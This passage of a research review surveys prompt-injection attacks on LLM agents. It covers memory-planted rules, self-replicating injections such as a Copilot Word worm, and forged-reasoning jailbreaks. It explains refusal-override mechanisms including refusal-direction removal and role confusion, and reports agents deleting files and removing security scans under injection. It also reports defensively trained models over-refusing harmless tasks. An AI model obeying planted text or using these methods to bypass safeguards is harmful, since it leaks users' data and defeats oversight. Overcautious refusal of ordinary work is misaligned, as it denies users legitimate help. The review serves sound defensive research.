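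Many of the rules didn't stay dormant until the later request. OpenClaw leaked information during the original session in 61% of runs on average. Claude Code running Qwen3-Max came closest to a sleeper attack, with leaks in 6.4% of the original sessions and 70.0% of the later tests.

Huang and colleagues also gave the agents up to five harmless quiz questions between the planting and the trigger. They report no general decline in the attack's success rate, because it sometimes rose from one step to the next. However, after five questions the rate was lower in all eight combinations of agent and task, and the average had fallen from about 80% to 67%. The rate fell only from 96.7% to 93.3% for the calendar rule on Claude Code, but from 36.7% to 10.0% for the email rule on OpenClaw.

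In the calendar tests, a safety reminder placed before and after the user's request cut the share of PDFs whose rule Claude Code saved from 83.3% to 6.7%, but for plain text the share fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. A warning in the prompt may be too late once a rule is in memory. In the later session, a similar reminder told the agent to get the user's confirmation before following a stored rule that might disclose information. This made almost no difference on either agent, and the agent still leaked information about 97% of the time.

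These results apply to a narrow set of conditions. The workspace was a set of local files that imitated an email account, a calendar, shared documents and a form. The study tested each rule with only one later request, written to match it, so it doesn't measure how often a user's ordinary work would trigger the rule. Both agents ran only on DeepSeek and Qwen models. The results for Claude Code are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave running on Claude, especially since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most of the action memories in the other study.

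| Study | What the text planted | What the agent kept | Trigger | Later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Orders or false details in tool results | Conversation history, memory notes or skills | A prepared harmless request | 26–69% on average, from planting to harm |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | False memories about the user in documents | Apparent user preferences and working habits | A related or unrelated task in a new session | 3–66% for related agent tasks, all stages combined |
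| Huang and colleagues | Rules in quiz questions | Rules for office tasks | A matching office task in a new session | 55.5% and 81.7%, once memory holds the rule |

The last column mixes different measures, so readers can't use it to rank the attacks. All three studies report that agents can save planted text and act on it later, but none measured how often this happens to real users.

### Text that copies itself

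In these studies the planted text stays with one agent. It can spread if that agent copies it into something other agents will read, as in Greshake and colleagues' mock email application in 2023. In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Schneier reproduces the abstract of a later paper on Morris II, which its creators describe as the first worm aimed at connected generative AI applications. Planted text can also reinforce itself within one agent when the agent updates its memory. Li and colleagues cite *Zombie Agents* (2026), by Yang and colleagues, as a study of this.

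OpenAI reported more examples on 25 September 2026, in a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". They came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's system for automatically attacking its own models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a test of indirect prompt injection, compared with 13% for human testers. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the planted text in each case was meant to make the agent do something harmful and also repeat the text somewhere that others could read it.

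In the email example, the agent included the whole incoming message in its reply, so the recipient got the planted text too. In another example, a fake system warning led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the planted text into a file. A third example imitated the summary that replaces a long conversation, and got the agent to remove a security scan from a build script, the file that tells a computer how to assemble a program. A longer attack on Slack, the workplace chat service, led an agent through a chain of messages until it reposted the planted text.

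All of this happened in simulation. The email and file examples used experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack example used GPT-5.5. Cross also points out that each published example shows one agent making a copy. None shows a second agent reading that copy and making another, which is how a worm spreads. OpenAI has since made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training so it can train future models to resist such attacks.

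In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, went further and showed that planted text could spread between Word documents through a real product, Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Willison (2026) quotes Måløy's description in *AI Worming through Word*. A user gives Copilot a document with hidden instructions as source material for a new one. Copilot may mistake the instructions for part of the user's request, change the new document accordingly, and copy the hidden instructions into it. The new document can then affect the next one in the same way, even if the original is no longer there.

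The hidden text was white, eight-point type. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that Word removes colour and font size before passing the text to the model, much like the extractors that kept white text on web pages. One instruction altered figures and another told the model to copy the hidden text. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) gives the example of a market analysis from the internet that changes the figures in a company's financial report. If someone later uses the report as a template, the attack can start again.

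Måløy told Microsoft about the problem in March, and The Next Web reported that the attack still worked 144 days later. He has withheld the exact text. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* adds that the attack survived a patch and an upgrade of the underlying model. According to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, the fixes made Måløy's original versions harder to use, but he could still reproduce the general type of attack. His report gives no evidence that anyone has used it against a real organization, and doesn't show that merely opening or sharing an infected document activates it.

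The text therefore spreads only when people keep using infected documents as sources. Suppose each infected document becomes a Copilot source for *n* new documents, and Copilot copies the hidden text into each with probability *p*. One infected document then produces *R* = *n* × *p* new ones on average. With invented values of *n* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, *R* is 0.6, and the fifth round produces about 0.08 infected documents for each original (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). If *p* is 0.5 instead, *R* is 1.5, and the fifth round produces about 7.6. A modest change in how often Copilot copies the text could thus determine whether an outbreak dies out or grows.

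Copying also makes planted text harder to remove, because after a few rounds someone would have to find every infected document and every memory note that an agent had saved from one. Labeling each note with its source would make this search easier.

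## Why can text that an agent reads displace its safety training?

Planted text can override a refusal without changing the model's weights. It only affects which of its learned behaviours the model produces.

In symbols, a model with weights θ gives each possible next token *y*ₜ a probability that depends on the input *x* and on the output so far:

π_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Safety training adjusts θ so that a refusal becomes the likely answer to a harmful request. After training, θ stays fixed, but an agent adds every page and file it reads to *x*, and each addition can shift the probabilities. Users usually want this. Millière gives the example of a model that picks up a translation task from a few pairs of sentences in its prompt. He argues that this ability, called in-context learning, also leaves models open to attack, so developers can't easily remove the weakness without making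 the models much less useful.

This explains how an override is possible, but not why some texts succeed and others fail. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations, which are compatible with one another, but none is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the reasons safeguards fail under certain attacks are still insufficiently understood.

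### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the lack of an enforced boundary matters in practice in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* In one test, a model has to judge whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative. The researchers add an unrelated question, asking what a group of crows is called, either to the instructions or to the sentence being judged. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question.

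The separation score considers only the questions that a model answers when they are in the instructions. It is the share of those that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data:

separation = (answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (answered in the instructions)

For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are in the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its score is 20/80, or 25%.

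Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 such items. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they are better at doing two tasks at once. GPT-4 scored only 20.8%, but a more careful prompt raised this to 95.3%. Even then, it answered roughly 400 questions that it should have treated as data (0.966 × 0.047 × 9,160 ≈ 416, where 0.966 is the share of questions it answered when they were in the instructions). GPT-4 also helped write the test items, which may have given it an advantage.

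The test probably exaggerates the problem for agents because the researchers put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. The tested models also date from 2024 or earlier. More importantly for refusal override, a model would not refuse a question about crows. The scores measure how readily models answer stray questions, which is closer to task hijacking.

GPT-4's separation score rose by almost 75 percentage points with no change to the architecture, so the missing boundary can't be the whole explanation. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the architecture and uses the same score in its evaluation. If a model of this kind scored well on separation but still followed planted text as often as an ordinary model, the missing boundary would not be the main cause.

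### Competing objectives and gaps in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training fails, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts safety in conflict with the other aims. In one attack, the researchers asked GPT-4 to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. The request was harmless in itself, so the model complied, and a refusal was then very unlikely to follow. When they replaced the phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. In another attack, they told the model not to use words that refusals usually contain. When they reversed these rules to encourage apologies, the model answered none of the harmful requests.

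The other failure is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could both follow requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Claude refused a request in plain English but complied with the encoded version. Attacks that exploited the two failures succeeded on all 32 requests taken from the developers' own safety tests, and on more than 96% of the harmful prompts overall.

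All of those attacks came through a chat window, so applying the two ideas to tool results takes some inference. Competing objectives might arise because the agent is trained to finish its task. For example, a planted page could claim that the agent has to send a scan of the user's passport to complete a hotel booking, making the agent choose between a safe action and an apparently helpful one. Mismatched generalization could matter because safety training probably contains many more requests typed by people than requests found in log files or spreadsheet cells.

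*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites a result that fits this second idea. A model trained to reject injected commands deleted a user account in 78% of attacks in which retrieved text presented the deletion as a quality check, while the original model refused. The retrieved text contained none of the words that the training had linked to attacks.

The competing-objectives explanation is harder to test, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterward as a conflict of aims. The experiments with "Hello!" and the reversed rules help, since they changed only the part of the prompt that was supposed to create the conflict. The mismatched-generalization explanation makes a clearer prediction, that safety training on a wide range of tool results should also protect against unfamiliar attacks. If this training protected only against attacks that resembled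 its examples, developers would have to anticipate each new form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the question by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that most jailbreaks exploit tension between the norms of being helpful, honest and harmless. When these norms conflict, a person can stop and work out which matters more in the situation. But in his view, safety training gives models only a tendency to respond safely to certain prompts, and reasoning before they answer has not fixed this. A model that reliably resolved new kinds of conflict would be evidence against this view.

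### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training may act mostly on the beginning of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training. Both versions received a harmful instruction followed by the first part of a harmful answer, and the researchers measured how much the two disagreed about the next token *v*. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

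*D* = Σᵥ π_trained(*v*) log [π_trained(*v*) / π_base(*v*)]

The divergence is zero when both versions give every token the same probability, and it grows as they differ. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives 0.30 and 0.70, the divergence is about 1.14. A few words into a harmful answer, both versions might give 0.05 and 0.95, and the divergence would be zero. The real measurements had roughly this pattern, with large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones later.

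Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers forced the Llama model without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they made the safety-trained models begin with the opening of a harmful answer, the share rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so safety training had not removed their ability to give those answers.

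This explains why text that gets a model to start its reply by complying can have such a large effect. The researchers wrote the model's first words themselves. A web page can't do that, but it can make some openings more likely than others. An agent might also be more exposed than a chatbot, because its next output is often a tool call, which has no natural place for a refusal like "I cannot". This last point is a guess, because the experiments used small chat models without tools.

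As a remedy for shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal, and found that this often made them more robust. If planted text overrode these models' safety training just as easily, shallow training would be a poor explanation for attacks on agents. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and its design has the model assess a request and record a decision before answering.

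### Refusal as a direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averages the activations for harmful and harmless instructions separately, then subtracts one average from the other to get a vector **r**, the "refusal direction".

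With **r̂** as the same direction scaled to length 1, the following formula removes it from an activation **x**:

**x**′ = **x** − **r̂** (**r̂**ᵀ**x**)

The number **r̂**ᵀ**x** measures how far the activation points in the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that multiple of **r̂** from **x**. If **x** = (5, 5) and **r̂** = (0.6, 0.8), then **r̂**ᵀ**x** is 7 and **x**′ is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to **r̂**. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that researchers can apply the formula at every layer and token while the model runs, or make an equivalent change to the weights.

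Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to give unsafe answers once the researchers removed the direction **r**. Adding **r** made them refuse harmless requests. Refusal therefore seems to depend on something fairly compact inside the model, which an attacker might be able to suppress without affecting its other abilities.

A web page can't do this calculation because it has no access to the activations, but the activations depend on the text in the context window. If a planted passage lowers **r̂**ᵀ**x** when the model is about to respond to a harmful request, the model is less likely to refuse. Researchers could test for this by measuring **r̂**ᵀ**x** with and without the passage. If overrides happened while the value stayed high, they would need another explanation.

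The direction doesn't explain why one passage lowers the number and another doesn't. It also has little to do with task hijacking, which need not involve anything the model would refuse. The single direction is probably a simplification, too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) found that removing the direction made one model produce nonsense. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such experiments as evidence that a direction is relevant to refusal, but not as proof that refusal works through it.

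There is also some evidence that a model can comply with a request while its activations still represent the request as harmful. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which models represented harmfulness separately from refusal, and jailbreaks suppressed only the refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmfulness becomes easier to detect in a model's activations as a harmful answer gets longer, if researchers insert the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn and read the activations there. If this also holds for agents, planted text would only need to stop the model from refusing a harmful request, without disguising the harm.

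### Text that sounds like someone else

Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, not from its role label. They call this role confusion. A command on a web page works when it sounds like the user, even though it is labeled as a tool result.

The researchers tested the idea with forged reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they learn to rely on it. The researchers had another language model write text that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that compliance was justified. They then added this text to harmful requests in the user's message. Without the forged reasoning, the six models tested refused nearly all such requests. With it, GPT-5 and its smaller versions complied with 17 to 52% of them, and the other three models complied with over 80%.

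The style of the forged text mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, almost as often as plausible ones (63%). Rewording the text so that it kept its argument but no longer sounded like the model's reasoning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

They also built classifiers, called role probes, that read a model's activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only how the labels affect the activations. They then tested the probes on a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labeled as the user's. Across four models, text in the style of a user still scored 76 to 88% as user text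 when it was labeled as a tool result.

The scores also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file of secrets from the user's computer, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest.

This explanation has the most direct evidence about ingested text, but the evidence has limits. The researchers could probably run probes only on open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the scores don't cover GPT-5. The wording that made a command look more like the user's may also have made it more persuasive for other reasons. The role confusion explanation would be much weaker if probes showed that a model identified tool results correctly but still obeyed them. It also doesn't explain corrupted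 facts, since a wrong product number doesn't need to sound like it came from anyone in particular.

OpenAI's researchers found the same attack independently. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that wrote a fake search result in the style of the target model's reasoning, including a made-up policy. The target model referred to this text as if it were its own earlier reasoning, then ran a command that sent simulated user data to the attacker.

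### Tests of refusal override from stored text

These experiments placed the attacker's text in different parts of the input and tested different outcomes:

| Experiment | Where the text appeared | Outcome tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Web page | Refusal override | Worked on Bing Chat; no success rate |
| Wei and colleagues | User's message | Refusal override | Over 96% of harmful prompts |
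| Ye and colleagues, chat | User's message | Refusal override | 17–52% on GPT-5 models; over 80% on three others |
| Ye and colleagues, agents | Web page | Upload of a secrets file | 56–70% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Tool result | Task hijacking | Below 4% on GPT-5.6 |

Only the Bing Chat demonstration combined an attacker's text on a page with a harmful request from the user, and it involved a product from early 2023. Forged reasoning worked both in the user's message and on a web page, so it would be surprising if forged reasoning in a stored document never led an agent to comply with a user's harmful request. But this is an inference, and the success rate could differ considerably from both rates that Ye and colleagues measured.

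A direct test would give an agent the same harmful requests with no document, with a harmless document, and with a planted document of similar length. Reading any outside material might weaken refusals, so comparing refusal rates between the harmless and planted documents would show how much the attacker's text had weakened them further.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers have responded by training models to pay more attention to where instructions come from. Wallace and colleagues describe an instruction hierarchy that ranks roles by privilege, with tool results below the user. The model learns to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. StruQ trains a model to follow only the instructions inside specially marked blocks of text. SecAlign uses preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each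 pair more likely.

Zverev and colleagues used preference optimization on seven open models, training them to prefer answers that dealt only with the original task over answers that responded to a stray question in the data. The average separation score rose from 37.5% to 95.5%. However, the models also became worse at following legitimate instructions. When the question was properly in the instructions, the share they answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0% on average, and from 83.3% to 16.5% for Llama-2. These results come from the researchers' own training, so they don't show how well StruQ or SecAlign performs.

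Li and Zhao report similar side effects in agents. In research they cite, models with this kind of defensive training failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The agents hadn't read any outside text yet, so the training had made them treat ordinary requests as suspect.

Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe. They argue that an action is harmful when it goes beyond what the user authorized, and that the model's input doesn't contain that information. Their argument is persuasive for permissions that nobody has written down, but less so for planted commands, because role labels mark which text came from a tool. Ye and colleagues found that models make poor use of those labels, though better training might correct this.

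### Training against an automated attacker

GPT-Red is OpenAI's attempt to do this on a large scale. The model learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it, a method called self-play. In each round, the system picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a place where a real attacker could plausibly insert text. GPT-Red can usually change one tool result or a few ordinary files. It tests attacks on the defending model and uses the responses to revise its text before submitting a final version.

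GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many different models. They then used its attacks when training GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

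The reported gains are large. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained on an instruction hierarchy but not with self-play, resisted 5.2% of attacks that used forged reasoning in a chat, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 through tool results, in scenarios it hadn't trained on, succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are attacks typed into the chat, and that the model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer. If so, OpenAI avoided the loss of usefulness that Zverev and colleagues saw in much smaller models.

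All of these figures come from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. In a more controlled experiment from the same paper, a smaller GPT-5 model became more robust when it trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one.

GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest tests. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets, along with the entire field of agentic coding. On these tests its robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so some kinds of attack may still work nearly half the time. (Errors in the scoring account for part of this, and no model could reach 100% on some tests.)

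Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its jailbreak training used conversations with a user, while its training with tool results focused on goals such as stealing data or running untrusted code. GPT-5.6's scores are therefore much better evidence about task hijacking than about refusal override.

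The results support mismatched generalization, because training on a wider range of attacks seems to have helped GPT-5.6 resist some that were not in its training. They fit less well with the view of Ye and colleagues that current defences mostly memorize known attacks. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6 wrote in its reasoning that a command came from a tool result and was therefore untrusted. It may have written this because it had learned to track sources, or because it had learned to write such a note whenever text resembles an attack. OpenAI could investigate this by running role probes on GPT-5.6. If commands in tool results still scored as user text, the model would be resisting them for some reason other than their source, and an attack in an unfamiliar style might still succeed.

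## Does reading outside material weaken refusals without any attacker?

A model that normally refuses a harmful request may comply after reading a web page on the same subject, even if nobody has planted anything in the page. Experiments that test whether planted text overrides refusals therefore have to separate its effect from that of the page's ordinary content.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, measured the effect of ordinary web pages with no attacker involved. They used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set with subjects including cybercrime, chemical weapons, misinformation and copyrighted text. For each request, a program searched the web and collected up to five real pages. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for stance, where 1 means the page opposes the behaviour and 5 means it supplies exactly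 what the request asks for. The final set contains 1,405 unmodified pages, all at least moderately relevant.

Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then answered the requests under four conditions:

- The model received only the harmful request.
- The researchers pasted the page's text into the prompt, followed by the request.
- The prompt contained the page's address and the request, and the model fetched the page with a tool before answering.
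- The model fetched the page after a harmless instruction to do so, and the user made the harmful request in the next message.

GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted any answer that scored 3 or more as harmful.

| What the model read | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page, pasted in | 2.47 |
| Relevant page, fetched one message before the request | 2.44 |
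| Relevant page, fetched for the request | 2.66 |
| – only pages that opposed the behaviour | 2.25 |
| – only pages that supplied what the request asked for | 2.91 |
| Irrelevant page, fetched for the request | 1.72 |

Fetching a relevant page for the request made all eight models more harmful on average. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. (An appendix gives 24.6% and 46.4%, so the increase was somewhere between 18 and 22 percentage points.)

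The increase was largest for cybercrime, at 1.50 points, and, leaving aside copyright, smallest for harassment, at 0.40. Requests for copyrighted text, a quarter of the total, already scored 3.14 without a page because the models reproduced the text from memory, so their scores had little room to rise.

### Pages that oppose the behaviour

Most surprisingly, the mean score with pages that opposed what the user wanted, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, was 2.25, which is 25% higher than with no page. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page to read. After fetching a fire-safety page that explained how to evacuate a building and record a threat, but not how to write one, it wrote a detailed threat in the first person and added a note that such threats are illegal.

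The 25% is an increase in an average rating, so it doesn't mean that the models gave 25% more harmful answers. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. This one starts at 1, and if it started at 0, the same 0.45-point increase would be 56% (0.45 / 0.80).

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The score rose for seven of the eight models, but the increase was statistically reliable for only five. For the four Qwen models, the paper's confidence intervals don't contain the differences reported in its main results. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the difference is 0.93 points, but the interval is 0.33 to 0.77. This mismatch occurs only in comparisons with the no-page condition, so perhaps the two analyses used different no-page scores for these models. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26 points, which would make the increase roughly 14%.

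### Does the topic unlock what the model already knows?

Irrelevant pages gave a mean score of 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. These pages covered malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, and some gave instructions. Reading about one harmful subject therefore didn't make the models more willing, on average, to help with another.

Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates knowledge the model already has about the subject, including harmful details that the page leaves out. They call this topical activation. To test it, they looked at 100 requests each for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. An opposing page had raised the harm score for 26 of the requests to the 7B model and 28 of those to the 14B model. In those cases, the pages scored only about 2 for harmfulness while the answers scored more than 4, so most of the harmful detail must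 have come from the model.

They also ran a masking test. GPT-4o rewrote each opposing page so that neutral placeholders replaced the terms specific to the harmful subject, while the warnings and sentence structure stayed the same. The researchers then measured the probability that the model's first token would be one that typically begins a refusal:

| What the model read | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
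|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The same page with its subject masked | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page of similar length | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Masking the subject restored most of the lost refusal probability. The unrelated page had little effect even though the model fetched it with the same tool, so the tool call alone can't explain the drop.

However, the test covers only 50 requests per model, all chosen because the page had already weakened the refusal. In such cases, almost any change to the page might bring some refusals back. The researchers could have checked this by masking an equal number of ordinary words. The measure is also rough, because the list of refusal tokens includes "I", which can begin a helpful answer too.

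One result fits topical activation less well. The researchers removed the same models' tendency to refuse and asked them to answer from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, an opposing page raised the harm score for 15.6% of the requests that the modified model could answer harmfully, but for 34.5% of those it couldn't. If the page mainly released stored knowledge, the opposite pattern would seem more likely. Nawal and colleagues point out that requests the model could answer often had high scores even without a page, which left less room for an increase. This is plausible, but it leaves the masking test and the irrelevant pages as the main evidence for topical activation.

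Both of those show that relevance matters, but neither shows how it weakens refusals. A relevant page might, for instance, make the request look more legitimate without making the model recall any particular knowledge. Measuring the refusal direction while a model reads relevant, masked and irrelevant pages could help distinguish these explanations.

### Does fetching a page commit the model to answering?

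The second proposed cause is commitment. The researchers argue that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on the request by fetching a page. The mean score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page for the request and 2.44 when it fetched the page before seeing the request. Seven of the eight models scored lower when they fetched the page first.

Nawal and colleagues combine the two causes in a simple formula for the increase over the no-page score:

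Δ*H* = α + β*B* + γ*s*

Here α is the effect of reading any relevant page, β is the effect of commitment, and *B* is 1 if the model fetches the page for the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't. γ is the effect of the page's stance, *s*, which runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for one that supplies what the user wants. The averages give β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22 and γ = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. An opposing page fetched for the request raised the score by 0.45, so α is about 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23. On these figures, relevance and commitment each account for about half of the Safe Source Paradox. But the formula only divides up the measured averages, so it can't show that these are the right causes.

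Splitting the interaction into two messages might reduce harm simply by giving the model a second chance to refuse. The researchers tested this on six of the models, using pages that supplied what the requests asked for. Fetching the page one message earlier lowered the score by 0.29 points. Putting a harmless greeting before the usual combined request lowered it by only 0.10, so the extra message explains at most about a third of the 0.29-point drop.

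They also checked whether a page's influence fades as the conversation continues. One trivia question between the fetch and the harmful request lowered the score by another 0.11 points, but a second lowered it by only 0.02 more. The difference therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the fetch and the request are in the same message.

These tests don't rule out a simpler explanation, that models may refuse more reliably when the harmful request is the last thing in the context window. When a model fetches a page for a harmful request, the page comes between the request and the answer. The request comes last when the model fetched the page earlier or the researchers pasted it in, and the scores for these two conditions are almost identical (2.44 and 2.47). Pasting the page after the request, with no tool call, would test this explanation.

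Fetching the page first did not make models less accurate on harmless trivia questions. Seven models answered 85.0% of them correctly when they fetched the page one message earlier and 68.5% when they fetched it for the question. An agent can fetch first only if it knows which page it needs before it sees the request, as when a user attaches a document.

### How far the results extend

The effects were much smaller on most commercial models. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.07 to 0.09 points, because these models refused nearly everything with or without a page. The increase was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These figures leave out copyright requests, for which the page often lowered the score. The commitment effect appeared in five of the six commercial models but reversed in the sixth, DeepSeek-V3, which gave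 more harmful answers when it had fetched the page earlier. All these models date from 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Each stance level uses different pages, which makes the effect of stance hard to isolate. A government safety notice and a hobbyist's instructions also differ in length, vocabulary and authority, and any of these could contribute to the difference in scores. The use of GPT-4o to score the answers is probably a smaller problem. Two people rescored 400 answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them, and their scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

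The main experiment also told the models which page to read. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents a harmful request and an optional tool, and counted how often the agents tried to fetch something. The rate ranged from 1.4% for o4-mini to 85.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. A model that refuses before it searches never reaches the page, so the effect would matter less for o4-mini than its scores suggest.

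Agents often read a summary or a few passages rather than a full page, but this offered only limited protection. With summaries of about 400 words, the average increase for six models fell from 0.92 to 0.58 points. When the models read only the five passages most relevant to the harmful request, the increase was still 0.88, which makes sense if relevance causes the problem. Filters also reduced the harm, but it remained higher when models read outside material than when they didn't.

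In all of these tests, the user asked for something harmful, so the results don't suggest that reading outside material will make an agent give harmful answers to harmless requests.

### Earlier findings and a newer test

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), the first large study of this effect, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from. For each question, a search program supplied the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with these paragraphs, mostly for the worse. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

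An and colleagues judged 94.7% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs safe, but Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions that came with safe sets. In some cases the model used harmless information harmfully. It drew on a paragraph about police GPS trackers to advise someone on evading pursuit. In others it added details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones.

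The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the documents, because the prompt that included them also had an instruction to answer from them, while the prompt without documents was worded differently. Some of the increase could come from the instruction to extract an answer, a task that safety training may rarely have paired with harmful questions. An and colleagues suspect something similar.

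In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let agents run their own searches. GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 57 to 63% with the open web. For a small Llama model, retrieving a single document caused most of the decline, and a deeper search added little to it. System prompts that asked the agents to consider safety usually restored some but not all of the refusals.

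Yu and colleagues conclude that the decline is largely independent of the retrieved content, but their experiments varied the amount and accuracy of the retrieved material, not its topic. An agent that searches for a harmful request will mostly find pages about that request, so nearly all the documents in their experiments were probably relevant. Their conclusion is compatible with the results for irrelevant pages if one relevant page is enough to cause most of the effect.

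The strongest reason for doubt comes from a newer study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), which tested five open models on 346 harmful questions. The models received each question with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, or with random harmless articles. Every model gave the most unsafe answers with the article containing the answer. With articles that were only on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed roughly at or below their no-document level, Phi was slightly above it, and only Qwen2.5-7B was clearly more harmful.

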